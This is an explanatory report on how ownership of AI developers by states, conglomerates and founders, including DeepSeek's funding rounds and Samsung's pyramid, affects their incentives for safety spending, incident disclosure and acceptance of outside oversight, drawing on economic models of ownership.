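# How state and conglomerate ownership of AI developers shapes their safety incentives

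## Who owns AI developers and how owners exercise control

An AI developer trains large AI models, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants, and decides when and on what terms to release them. Many developers belong to a larger company or a state. Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising, owns Google DeepMind. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund created Humain. In South Korea, the Samsung and LG groups, better known for phones and appliances, train their own models. Owners appoint directors, approve budgets and dismiss managers, so they can influence how much a developer spends on preventing harm, what it tells outsiders after a failure, and how it treats inspectors.

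Research on how owners influence companies is much older than the AI industry. Economists and lawyers have compared state-owned mines, power plants and banks with private ones, and traced how money and blame move within family-controlled groups of companies. Applying their findings to AI requires knowing who owns each developer and how much power the owner actually has.

### Forms of ownership

A government may fully own a developer, which is then either a company whose shares all belong to the state or a public research body without shares. The broader term "state-owned enterprise" covers any company that a government controls through its shares. A majority of the votes gives the government control, and a smaller block often does too when the other shares are spread among many holders.

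Governments also buy stakes too small to give control, either directly or through investment funds. A developer with such a shareholder is state-backed. However, a small stake, sometimes a single share, can carry special powers such as a veto or a board seat. This is called a golden share, and it may let a government block some of a company's actions even if the government cannot run the company. The British government made golden shares well known in the 1980s, when it sold off state companies but kept the right to block certain takeovers.

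In the private sector, some developers are divisions of a listed company. A division has no shares of its own, so investors can buy into it only through shares in the parent. Its head is an employee, whom the parent can replace. Other developers are subsidiaries in a business group, a set of legally separate companies under common control; the Korean *chaebol* are the best-known examples. A subsidiary has its own board and accounts, and sometimes its own outside shareholders. Here, "conglomerate" means any large parent or business group in which AI development is one business among several. A third type of developer is a company whose founders have taken outside money but kept control.

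### Control rights and cash-flow rights

Control rights are the power to decide what a company does. Cash-flow rights are the claim to its profits. In a simple company with one kind of share the two go together, but a chain of companies separates them. Suppose a family holds 51% of a holding company, and the holding company holds 51% of an AI developer. The family elects the holding company's board, that board votes the 51% stake in the developer, and so the family chooses the developer's directors. Of each dollar of profit that the developer pays out, though, only 51 cents reach the holding company, and the family's share of those is 51%:

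0.51 × 0.51 = 0.2601

The family thus has full control with a claim to about 26% of the profits. Adding a third company to the chain, again with a 51% stake, would reduce that claim to about 13% without reducing the family's control. Economists call such a chain a pyramid.

The family bears only 26 cents of every dollar that an accident costs the developer, but it also bears only 26 cents of every dollar that the developer spends on precautions. If all costs and benefits stayed inside the developer, these two effects would cancel, and the family's small stake would not by itself lead it to neglect safety. The separation of ownership and control matters when some costs or benefits fall outside the developer, for example when another family company profits from an early release or when a scandal hurts the family's name everywhere.

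Special share classes can also separate control from ownership, without a chain of companies. If founders' shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, founders with just over 9.1% of the shares can outvote everyone else. Mark Zuckerberg has roughly 60% of the votes at Meta with about 13% of the shares. A limited partnership can go further, because the managing partner can decide everything while contributing almost none of the money. A charter can also let a body with no claim on profits choose the directors.

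### Where the developers stand

The table places the main developers as of December 2026. Several fit more than one form.

| Developer | Form | Who holds control |
|---|---|---|
| Technology Innovation Institute (TII) | Full state ownership | Abu Dhabi's government, through its Advanced Technology Research Council |
| Humain | State-owned enterprise | Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund |
| China Telecom's AI unit | Subsidiary of a state-owned enterprise | China's central government |
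| Sber | State-owned enterprise with listed shares | The Russian state, with 50% plus one share |
| G42 | Private company with state-linked shareholders | Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, its chairman |
| Z.ai | State-backed developer with listed shares | Its founders and their allies |
| DeepSeek | Founder-controlled and state-backed | Liang Wenfeng |
| Mistral | Founder-controlled and state-backed | Its founders |
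| Google DeepMind | Division of a listed company | Alphabet, where two founders have about half the votes |
| Meta | Division of a listed company | Mark Zuckerberg |
| Alibaba | Division of a listed company | A partnership of senior managers that nominates most directors |
| xAI | Part of a conglomerate, SpaceX | Elon Musk |
| Naver | Listed company heading a business group | Its management and its founder, Lee Hae-jin |
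| LG | Subsidiary in a business group | The Koo family, through the holding company LG Corp |
| Samsung | Division of a listed company inside a business group | The Lee family |
| OpenAI | Company under a nonprofit | The OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | Company whose board majority a trust elects | The trust and the board |

Samsung is a real example of pyramid ownership. Lee Jae-yong, who heads the group, personally holds less than 2% of Samsung Electronics, the company that develops its models. He also holds about a fifth of Samsung C&T, a construction and trading company. Samsung C&T is the largest shareholder of Samsung Life Insurance, and the two together hold roughly 13% of Samsung Electronics. These stakes are far below the 51% in the textbook example, but they are enough for control because no rival shareholder has a comparable block. Naver's largest shareholder is the National Pension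 Service, a public fund, with around 9%. Naver therefore technically meets the definition of state-backed, but a pension fund that invests in most large Korean companies is a different sort of owner from a ministry with plans for AI.

G42 is harder to classify as state-owned or private. Its chairman is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of the president. Its shareholders include Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund, and Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in 2024 and received a board seat. A share register cannot show where a ruling family's private wealth ends and the state's begins, so findings about state-owned enterprises may apply to G42 more fully than its legal form suggests.

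Mistral's founders have kept control of the French company. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML held about 11% after investing in 2025, and the French state's investment bank has a small stake. xAI, which Elon Musk started as a separate company, became part of SpaceX in February 2026, so its chatbot business now shares an owner and a balance sheet with a rocket and satellite business. Alibaba develops the Qwen models and has also invested in rival Chinese labs.

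OpenAI and Anthropic, which no conglomerate owns, serve as comparison cases. At OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. Later investors have diluted both stakes, but the foundation still appoints the directors. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect most of the board, while Amazon and Google hold large stakes without control. Among sovereign funds, Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI, and funds from Singapore and Qatar have invested in Anthropic. Proposals for US government stakes would make the developers' home state a shareholder too.

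The term "state-backed" covers most of the industry, so the label alone predicts little about a developer's safety incentives. It matters more whether the government shareholder also regulates the developer, and what its shares allow it to do. The best-documented cases are in China.

### How the Chinese state invests in AI companies

Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, examined the 15 companies that China's science ministry named "AI National Champions" between 2017 and 2019. Each champion leads one field, such as autonomous vehicles for the search company Baidu or medical imaging for Tencent, the owner of WeChat. From annual reports and other company documents the two legal scholars collected the share of equity in state hands as of December 2024. The average is 6.17%, and ten of the fifteen have no state equity at all. The other five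 are these:

| Company | Business | State equity |
|---|---|---|
| Hikvision | Video surveillance | 41.6% |
| Yitu | Facial recognition | 23.72% |
| Ping An | Insurance and finance | 13.43% |
| iFlytek | Voice recognition | 13.25% |
| Qihoo 360 | Internet security | 0.56% |

Hikvision raises the average considerably; without it, the average for the remaining fourteen companies is about 3.6%. According to the paper's text, only three companies have state equity and Hikvision is majority state-owned. The table contradicts both statements and is more likely to be correct, since its entries produce the stated average. However, its figures cover only the listed parent, or the main operating company where there is no listed parent, so a state fund's stake in a subsidiary is recorded as zero.

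That gap matters because a golden share in China, often a stake of just 1%, can give its holder a veto over investment plans and the appointment of executives. Cheng and Lim trace these shares to 2013, when the Communist Party proposed "special management shares" for state media companies under restructuring. State bodies later extended the practice to private internet and AI companies. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, controls one holder, the China Internet Investment Fund. The fund has bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba, both of which have entries of zero in the table.

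Board seats are a more ordinary way for owners to exercise control. A subsidiary of the state-owned operator China Mobile agreed to buy 15% of iFlytek, a stake that had shrunk to about 12% by 2021. The subsidiary promised not to buy more without the consent of iFlytek's controlling shareholders. In return, iFlytek set up a strategy committee under its board to advise on long-term plans, large investments and research priorities. The subsidiary nominates at least one member of this committee and also fills one seat on the board and another on the supervisory board. At Ping An, the chairman and Party secretary of Shenzhen Investment Holdings, a state company that owns 5.29% of Ping An's shares, sits on the board and on its strategy and investment committee.

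Ping An says it adopted every suggestion its committee members made. Cheng and Lim take this as a sign that the committee has real influence, but it is weak evidence, because the members may propose only what the managers already want.

Where the state has no shares, personal ties may give it similar influence. Pony Ma of Tencent, Robin Li of Baidu and Liu Qiangdong of the online retailer JD.com have all held seats in national political bodies. Earlier research that the paper cites found that only five of China's 100 largest private companies had a founder or controlling figure without formal ties to the party-state. Officials can use these ties to make their wishes known, and founders can use them to be heard when new rules are under discussion.

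The paper gives several reasons why a state with ample money would take only small stakes. A company without visible state ownership attracts less suspicion from foreign regulators, especially in the United States, and can expand abroad more easily. Private managers also decide faster than officials. In much of the economy, Beijing now prefers indirect steering to formal ownership. On this account, the state influences strategy and leaves daily operations to the company, which adjusts through what the paper calls "internalized awareness of political expectations".

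It is difficult to tell how much of that awareness comes from the shares. A Chinese developer with no state shareholder still needs permits, public contracts and the goodwill of officials, and its managers would read political signals just as carefully. Cheng and Lim did not set out to measure outcomes, and they acknowledge that public documents cannot reveal every channel of influence. They show that the state has seats and vetoes in some companies, but not that those companies behave differently, on safety or anything else, from the ten without state equity. The ministry also drew up its list before the current language-model developers, including DeepSeek and Z.ai, became important.

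### DeepSeek's funding rounds

DeepSeek, a leading model developer, shows the same pattern, and more of its figures are public. The Hangzhou company had no outside investors before 2026. Its money came from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, also founded (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*).

DeepSeek's first outside round closed in June 2026 and raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion. The Information, an American technology publication, reported the terms, citing two people with direct knowledge. Reuters could not independently verify the report, and DeepSeek did not respond to questions, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises over USD 7 bln in debut funding round*. *DeepSeek首次融资落地*, from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, gives the fullest breakdown. It reports that Liang personally put in 20 billion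 yuan, Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion, while JD.com, the games company NetEase and the investment firm IDG Capital put in 3 billion each.

These outside investors put their money into a limited partnership that Liang manages, rather than buying shares in DeepSeek itself. They have no votes in DeepSeek and cannot sell for five years, but they received privileged financial information and a preferential right to invest in later rounds. Liang's team also asked to check the identity of everyone behind the participating funds.

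The National AI Industry Investment Fund, a state fund, got different terms from other investors. It put about 1 billion yuan directly into DeepSeek, received voting rights, and can sell its stake at any time.

东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) describes company records from July that show the fund with about 0.28% of DeepSeek and the investors' partnership with about 8.52%. Reports differ on the company's value. The terms reported by 机器之心 imply about 338 billion yuan, while Jiang's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026) cites a source who put it at about 400 billion. If the fund paid 1 billion yuan for the 0.28% stake shown in the records, the company was worth roughly 350 billion.

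The national fund's 0.28% stake in DeepSeek is too small to outvote the founder, but it makes the fund a direct shareholder. Under Chinese company law, a shareholder in a limited company can read the minutes of its meetings and ask to inspect its books. The other investors lack these rights in DeepSeek because they are partners in a separate entity. The fund's freedom to sell also gives it some influence, since a sale would be a public sign of displeasure. But the reported terms include no veto or board seat, so on present evidence the stake is weaker than a golden share.

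State-owned investors supplied about 27% of the 105.5 billion yuan DeepSeek raised in its second round, against 2% in June. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* disclosed the details in October 2026, and 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) summarizes them in Chinese. The state-owned investors included the telecom operators China Mobile and China Telecom, the insurer China Life and the investment banks CICC and Citic Securities. The national AI fund added another 1 billion yuan. Across both rounds, state investors supplied about 19% of the money. The second round doubled in size during the talks, partly because the price in China of a server with eight advanced Nvidia chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan, and partly because DeepSeek wanted a reserve in case the AI boom ended.

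The new investors again entered through a partnership, which now holds 17.3% of DeepSeek at a company value of about 615.5 billion yuan, according to registration records cited in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. They again have no votes, according to 郑's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (2026). Liang controls the partnership through its managing partner, a company in which he holds 99% and which supplied only 0.0001% of the partnership's capital.

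*千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (智东西, 2026) lists the partners, which allows the reported figures to be checked. Tencent's 10 billion yuan equals 9.5653% of the partnership, so the partnership must have raised about 104.5 billion yuan, 1 billion less than the reported total. The national fund's reported contribution matches this gap, and the fund is not among the 31 partners, so it probably invested directly again, which would bring its stake to around 0.4%. The partners with evident state links, from China Mobile to a fund tied to the state-owned chipmaker SMIC, hold about 26% of the partnership. Adding the national fund's 1 billion yuan brings the state-linked share to about 27%, as reported. DeepSeek has not confirmed the arrangement.

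By the same arithmetic, state investors now have a claim on about 5% of DeepSeek's profits, but less than a tenth of that holding carries votes. China Mobile invested about 8 billion yuan in the round, eight times as much as the national fund, but cannot vote. Formal state control has therefore not grown in proportion to state investment. The telecom operators can still influence DeepSeek informally, because they are large business partners whose cloud services offer its models.

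The structure may not last. 郑 reports that DeepSeek has hired Citic Securities, one of its new shareholders, to prepare a stock market listing in Shanghai. A listing would end the five-year ban on sales early and require DeepSeek to publish its accounts, its risks and the identity of its main shareholders.

### Three outcomes to predict

Owners could affect many kinds of developer conduct, but three bear most directly on safety. Each needs a definition that fits both a Gulf research institute and a division of Alphabet.

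Safety investment is what a developer gives up to make serious harm from its models less likely or less severe. It includes money, staff and computing power for testing, security and research on controlling models. It also includes revenue lost when a developer delays or cancels a release, which can exceed all the rest. Work to keep a chatbot from giving politically forbidden answers does not count, even if a company classifies it as "safety". No accounting standard requires developers to report any of this, so outsiders rely on indirect signs. The most common is whether a developer has a safety framework, meaning published rules for testing models for severe risks and acting on the results. Only the developer's later conduct can show whether it follows the framework.

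Incident disclosure means telling regulators or the public about a failure, a harm or a near miss. Disclosure varies in speed and detail, and a confidential report to a ministry differs from a public one. The number of published incidents is a treacherous measure, because it is the product of three things:

published incidents = incidents that occur × share that the developer detects × share of those that it publishes

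A developer may have published no incidents because it is careful, because it fails to detect them, or because it doesn't disclose them. An owner can influence all three. Better monitoring can also make a developer's record look worse, because it finds more incidents to report.

Acceptance of outside oversight is willingness to submit to testing, auditing, inspection or orders by bodies that neither the developer nor its owner controls. A developer shows it by giving testers access before a release, acting on their findings and obeying orders that cost it money. Compliance under threat of a heavy fine reveals less about the owner than access that no law requires. A safety team at Alphabet's headquarters that reviews a Google DeepMind model does not provide outside oversight, because it is part of the owner. The same is true of an Abu Dhabi government office that reviews a model from TII,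 even if the office has inspectors, legal powers and the title of regulator.

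## Why an owner's goals change what is spent on safety

Many safety decisions are too detailed for a law or contract to settle in advance. A developer must decide how long to test a model, how many people should work on security, and whether a strange test result justifies a delay. The owner makes the final decision on these matters, so the owner's goals affect how much the developer spends on safety. Economists have studied the same problem in public services such as prisons, which a government can run itself or pay a private company to run.

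### Cutting costs and improving quality

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models this choice, starting from the gaps in contracts. A government can specify how many meals a prison serves, but not every situation in which a guard may use force. The prison's owner decides whatever the contract leaves open.

In the model, a manager can look for ways to cut costs, which usually lower quality somewhat, and for ways to improve quality. A private manager who owns the prison can cut costs without permission and keep the savings, but must negotiate with the government to be paid for an improvement. The model assumes that they split the gain equally. A public manager needs the government's approval for both kinds of change and has less bargaining power, because the government could hire someone else and still use part of the idea.

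Let *c* be the cost saved by a cut, *b* the quality lost through it, and *β* the gain from an improvement after its running costs. Let *λ*, between 0 and 1, be the share of an idea's value that the government would lose if it replaced the manager. Leaving aside the cost of developing the ideas, the gains are:

- private owner: c + ½β
- public manager: (λ/2) × (c − b + β)
- society as a whole: c − b + β

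The quality lost to a cost cut does not reduce the private owner's gain, so the owner has no reason to care about it. That loss does reduce the public manager's gain, but the manager receives at most half of any gain and so has little reason to look for new ideas.

Suppose an AI developer could save $10 million by shortening its safety testing, but the loss of safety would cost society $14 million. A private owner would make the cut because it keeps the savings and doesn't bear the social cost. Under public ownership, the government would weigh both and refuse. Now suppose the developer could spend $5 million on a better system for monitoring its models, which would be worth $12 million. A private owner who can bargain for half of that value would receive $6 million, so it would build the system. A public manager can bargain only over *λ*, the share of the value that would be lost if the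 manager were replaced. If *λ* is one half, the manager would receive a quarter of the total value, or $3 million, which is less than the system costs, and so would not build it.

| | Private ownership | Public ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter testing | Yes | No |
| Better monitoring | Yes | No |
| Change in safety | −14 + 12 = −2 | 0 |
| Total gain to society | 10 − 14 + 12 − 5 = 3 | 0 |

With these numbers, public ownership is safer, but private ownership is better for society overall. The overall ranking is fragile, because private ownership would leave society worse off by 1 if the cut lowered safety by 18 instead of 14.

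The cut in the example destroys more than it saves. Hart and colleagues assume the opposite in their main model and set this case aside as easy to analyze. Here the government has a reason to pay the private owner not to make the cut. If they split the gain equally, the payment would be 12, and the owner would earn more by threatening the cut than by making it. The example assumes that no such deal takes place, which is realistic for AI because the people at risk are numerous and rarely know what a developer has cut.

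Hart and colleagues conclude that private ownership always lowers costs but may raise or lower quality. Public ownership is clearly better only if cost cuts do great damage and either improvements matter little or public managers have strong reasons to make them.

Most AI developers do not work under a government contract, but the paper notes that regulation can also be read as an incomplete contract. A larger difference is that the government in the paper's model pays for better quality, whereas nobody pays for much of AI safety. Most of the people a developer protects from an AI-assisted cyberattack are not its customers. If customers value only 4 of the 12 that the monitoring system is worth, the private owner gains 2 and does not build it either. Private owners therefore have an advantage in safety that customers notice, such as reliable answers, but much less of one in preventing harm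 to outsiders.

Competition also gives developers little reason to prevent harm to outsiders. In the model, private supply works perfectly when customers can judge quality and choose among competing suppliers, because a supplier that lowers quality must also lower its price, but harm to outsiders does not lower the price. Competition may even increase this harm, since a careful developer can lose customers to a faster one. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns of a race to the bottom for this reason.

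The assumption that public managers are easy to replace also fits AI poorly, because few people can lead the training of an advanced model. If *λ* is close to 1, a public lab's managers have nearly as much reason to improve safety as a private owner. But a later paper, *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership*, instead attributes weak public incentives to managers' expectation that the state will cover their losses, which is stronger when they lack control rights. If so, even an irreplaceable scientist at a state lab would have weak incentives.

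### Which parts of AI safety can be measured

Owners can also cause neglect unintentionally through what they reward. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In one of its examples, teachers paid according to their students' test scores may drill the skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. A school may do better to pay a fixed wage, even though test scores are available and teachers would respond to a bonus. In general, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete for the same time.

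The head of an AI lab faces this problem in an acute form. Users, revenue and benchmark scores appear every week, while the benefit of good safety work is an accident that does not happen. A bonus tied to revenue draws effort away from safety even if the owner sincerely wants both. Some parts of AI safety are easier to check than others:

| Part of safety | Easier to check | Harder to check |
|---|---|---|
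| Testing before release | Whether the developer ran the required tests | How hard the testers looked for dangerous behavior |
| Security | Whether access controls meet a standard | Whether a skilled spy could still steal the model |
| Resources | Staff numbers and computing power | Whether managers listen to the safety staff |
| Model behavior | How often a model refuses harmful requests in a fixed test | What it does in situations that nobody tested |
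| Release decisions | Whether someone signed a risk assessment | Whether a bad result would have stopped a profitable release |

Rules tend to cover what is easier to check. The American Correctional Association, which accredits US prisons, had 463 standards for adult prisons when Hart and colleagues wrote. Most required a prison to have written rules on a subject but did not specify what those rules should be. A law that requires developers to publish a safety framework but leaves its content to them has the same weakness.

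Companies can also meet a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. ESMOR, which ran a detention center in New Jersey, had a contract that specified what types of workers it should hire, but it still hired guards whose experience was in guarding warehouse goods. When a riot broke out in 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. An AI developer could likewise satisfy a testing requirement with inexperienced testers and a short deadline.

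Even outcomes can be hard to compare. A private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries over 15 months, while two state prisons reported 21 and 51. The state's evaluation rated all three highly and played down the difference, because the prisons may have reported injuries differently. Counts of published AI incidents may also differ because of how incidents are reported.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest, as a partial remedy, putting the tasks that are easy to measure in one job and the others in another. For an AI developer this would mean a safety team with fixed pay, its own budget and no responsibility for product deadlines. Such a team lasts only as long as those in control want it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that managers put short-term revenue growth ahead of long-term safety, and gives OpenAI's "superalignment" team as an example. OpenAI created the team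 to work on controlling future superhuman systems and later disbanded it. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI at the time, so removing the profit motive at the top was not enough to protect the team.

The theory also implies that public employment has an advantage, because a civil servant on a fixed salary gains little from rushing a release. But this advantage disappears if the government starts to reward something measurable that conflicts with safety.

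### What politicians want from a company

Hart and colleagues' main model assumes a government that wants what is best for the public. Shleifer and Vishny, in *Politicians and Firms* (1994), assume instead that politicians use companies to win support. They give many examples. The Italian state steel company built plants that employed people but never produced anything. French politicians chose to build Concorde, a supersonic airliner, rather than a plane with a larger market. Crédit Lyonnais, a French state bank, lost billions on loans to friends of the Socialist Party.

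Their model shows why a politician might prefer power over a company to ownership of it. Suppose a politician wants a company to keep unneeded workers, at a cost of $10 million a year. If the state owns the whole company, the treasury loses $10 million in profits. If the state owns only 1% of the shares but can still give the order, the treasury loses $100,000 and private shareholders lose the rest. A golden share can come close to this arrangement. According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, the Trump administration used its golden share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. With similar powers over an AI developer, a government could demand a release before an election or a summit, and other shareholders would bear most of the cost of any resulting accident.

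Political goals can sometimes favor safety. Hart and colleagues point out that overstaffing can raise quality, and suggest that some European state airlines offered better service than its cost justified. A minister who expects blame for an AI disaster might likewise pay for more testing than a private owner would. But state companies in Eastern Europe were among the worst polluters, which suggests that politicians may care more about jobs and output than about harm that voters cannot easily trace to them.

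Politicians can also influence companies they do not own. Shleifer and Vishny prove that if politicians and managers can freely exchange subsidies and bribes, ownership makes no difference to what the company does, because the two sides reach the same bargain either way. Ownership matters when something limits these deals, such as honest officials or public anger at subsidies for profitable companies. A private AI developer that depends on a government for chips, permits or contracts may therefore behave much like a state-owned one.

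### The case for and against public ownership of AI labs

These assumptions separate the two sides of a current American debate. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes turning the two companies into public agencies if investors abandon them. A body similar to a national laboratory would develop the models under congressional supervision, and public utilities would run the data centers. Schneier, a security expert, and Sanders, a data scientist, argue that market incentives corrupted companies whose founders had promised to serve humanity. They think public labs could be more open, cooperate instead of competing, and limit the computing power they use for training.

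Schneier and Sanders's argument for public ownership assumes that the government would act for the public and that private owners' cost cuts do serious damage. Both assumptions favor public ownership in Hart and colleagues' model, but for public ownership to be the better choice, public managers must also keep improving safety, or improvements must matter little. Improvements matter a great deal in AI, because nobody yet has a reliable method for controlling very capable models. Schneier and Sanders answer that public institutions have produced major advances in spaceflight, telecommunications and nuclear power. But they would also cut pay to civil service levels and let employees who object leave, so some of the people most able to improve safety might go to the remaining private labs.

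Another argument for public ownership is that private companies may be unable to keep very powerful AI safe and secure, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests. A state has intelligence agencies that can detect foreign spies, for example. But those agencies could also protect a private lab, so the argument supports government help with security more clearly than public ownership.

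The R Street Institute opposes both full nationalization and smaller government stakes. In a June 2026 essay, it argues that either would slow innovation, reward companies with political connections, weaken the United States against foreign rivals, and give officials power over what AI models may say. It cites reports by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, that describe political interference in state-owned enterprises. This argument depends on politicians having goals of their own, as Shleifer and Vishny assume, and on public managers having little reason to innovate.

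R Street's case also depends on its claim that taxes and generally applicable regulations can deal with concerns about AI. If they can, private ownership is the better choice in Hart and colleagues' model, because regulation prevents the harmful cuts and private owners still have stronger reasons to innovate. It is plausible that regulation can prevent cuts to access controls and required tests, but much less so for the thoroughness of testing or the willingness to delay a release, which a regulator can hardly specify. R Street's praise of competition has a similar gap, because customers choose an AI model for its usefulness to them, not its safety to others.

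*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) makes the more drastic argument that AI is a weapon of mass destruction and must not be left to oligarchs. Hart and colleagues favor private manufacturers of weapons, because a government can specify how a weapon should perform and because innovation matters greatly. But they oppose private control of nuclear weapons or armed forces, because the owner could demand a huge payment in an emergency. A government can immediately dismiss a general it suspects of treason, but with a private company it might have to wait for a clear breach of contract, which could be too late.

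Applied to AI, this reasoning supports giving the government the power to stop a dangerous model early. It does not show that the government should run the labs, since a regulator with the right to inspect models and halt releases could have that power without owning anything. A small ordinary shareholding would not provide it. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (2026) suggests that a state stake of 1% to 5% could instead serve as "political insurance" for the companies, and therefore proposes that companies with public stakes should not be exempt from liability or safety regulation.

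### When the state wants to win a race

The case for public ownership is weakest when the government wants speed above all. In the earlier example, the government refused a cut that saved 10 and lowered safety by 14. Suppose the cut also allows an earlier release, which is worth another 6 to a government that fears a rival. The cut now brings 16, more than the 14 lost in safety, so the government approves it. Requiring government approval protects safety only while the government values the lost safety more than what it gains from the cut.

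The US Department of War (2026) stated such a preference in an AI strategy issued in January by its secretary, Pete Hegseth. The strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. It lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove, and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. It also calls for the military to receive new models within 30 days of their public release.

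The strategy's performance measures are a clear example of the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described. Project leaders must report monthly how fast they deploy AI, and future funding depends mainly on measures of use and "mission impact". Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* (2026) objects that the department measures success by the rate of adoption instead of reliability or performance, which is an overstatement because mission impact should capture some failures. Still, managers who report their speed every month have a strong reason to shorten tests whose benefits are not reported.

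The department is a customer of AI developers, not their owner, so the strategy is only indirect evidence of how a state would run a lab. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (The Cairo Review, 2026) describes the department's dispute with Anthropic, which accepted national security work but refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The strategy, by contrast, requires contracts to allow "any lawful use". A private company could refuse and bear the consequences, while the manager of a state-owned lab would need the government's permission to refuse.

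A state in a race to develop AI would still attend to some parts of safety. It has strong reasons to protect its models from foreign spies, perhaps stronger than a private owner's, and it does not want weapons that fail when its own soldiers use them. It has less reason to prevent harm abroad, or harm that appears only after the race is over.

A government could also end the race between its country's labs by taking ownership and merging them, but this could intensify the race with other countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for similar reasons that a single project led by the United States and its allies would probably be safer than competing companies, especially if it had a clear lead. But it also warns that other states might respond by racing and taking shortcuts on safety. The benefit of a merger therefore depends on how other states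 react, which the government does not control.

A government that wants AI developed quickly also has reasons not to take over its labs. The Cairo Review argues that a Chinese lab under state ownership could lose its best researchers and fall behind, even with privileged access to computing power. It expects Beijing to take over private labs only if indirect steering fails. The states most eager for speed may therefore own little of their AI industry but still use contracts and access to chips to push developers to move faster.

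## State ownership, government rescue and risk-taking

A government that owns an AI developer, or depends on one, may have to rescue it if it runs out of money. Managers who expect a rescue have less to lose from a bad decision, so state ownership should in theory lead companies to take more risks. It does seem to have that effect among banks, but the largest study of privatized companies in other industries linked state ownership to less risk-taking.

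### The soft budget constraint

The Hungarian economist János Kornai described the problem around 1980, after studying state factories in socialist Hungary. The state kept factories open even when they lost money year after year, by giving them subsidies, tax relief, cheap loans or permission to raise prices, and their managers learned to count on this help. In economics textbooks, a "budget constraint" is the rule that a household cannot spend more than it has. Kornai called the factories' constraint soft because the state would rescue them.

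*Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) clarified the concept so that it covers market economies as well as socialist ones. A private bank may keep lending to a failing customer to avoid writing off its earlier loans, and an elected government may save a large employer. The manager's expectation of help softens the constraint, and that expectation can exist before any rescue has taken place.

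Kornai and colleagues compare the soft budget constraint with other problems of commitment, in which a promise makes sense when it is made but not when it has to be kept. Suppose a government puts $10 billion into an AI project that goes badly. Finishing it would take another $5 billion and produce something worth $7 billion. The government would never have started the project if it had known it would spend $15 billion to get $7 billion. But the first $10 billion can't be recovered, so paying $5 billion to get $7 billion is better than stopping. Managers who foresee this can propose weak projects, and a threat to stop funding will deter them only if they believe it.

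Rescue also makes risky bets cheaper. Suppose a developer can make a bet with an even chance of gaining $100 million or losing $120 million. On average it loses $10 million, so a company that bears its own losses would refuse. If the state would cover half the loss, the company would gain 100 or lose 60, an average gain of 20, and would accept. More generally, let *p* be the chance of a gain *G*, *L* the possible loss, and *s* the share of the loss that the state covers. The company profits on average from the bet if:

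p × G > (1 − p) × (1 − s) × L

In this example, the state needs to cover only a little more than a sixth of the loss to change the company's decision.

Government rescue weakens safety most when the state pays only after a disaster. Suppose a precaution costs a company $5 million and lowers the chance of a $200 million loss by four percentage points. It saves $8 million on average, so it is worth buying. If the state would cover half the loss, the company would save only $4 million on average and would not buy the precaution. But if the state also covered half of every expense, the company would pay only $2.5 million for the precaution, which would make it worth buying again.

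Managers' career concerns, however, can discourage risk-taking. The head of a state company rarely receives much of the gain from a successful bet, and a visible failure can end their career even if the government rescues the company. If officials decide who gets promoted, a manager may refuse even bets that are good for the company and avoid anything that could embarrass a minister.

### Evidence from privatized companies

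*The role of state and foreign owners in corporate risk-taking* (Boubakri, Cosset and Saffar, 2013) tested which effect is stronger, using data on 381 newly privatized companies in 57 countries. Such companies suit the question because governments often sell only some of the shares, so the state's stake varies widely. Companies in which the state kept a larger stake took less risk, while those with more foreign ownership took more.

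The size of the effect comes from an earlier version with 190 companies in 36 countries, Boubakri, Cosset and Saffar (2011), in *Corporate Risk-Taking in Privatized Firms*. None of the companies was a bank or other financial firm, and more than a quarter were utilities. The three economists measured risk-taking by how much a company's return on assets, meaning its profit before interest and taxes divided by its total assets, varied over four years:

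risk-taking = standard deviation of (profit ÷ total assets) over four years

A company whose return alternates between 4% and 8% scores about 0.02. The average in the sample was 0.033.

| Change in state influence | Risk-taking before | Risk-taking after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| State's share rises from 13% to 65% | 0.041 | 0.026 | 37% |
| State keeps a majority of the shares | 0.039 | 0.024 | 38% |
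| A current or former politician sits on the board | 0.036 | 0.022 | 39% |

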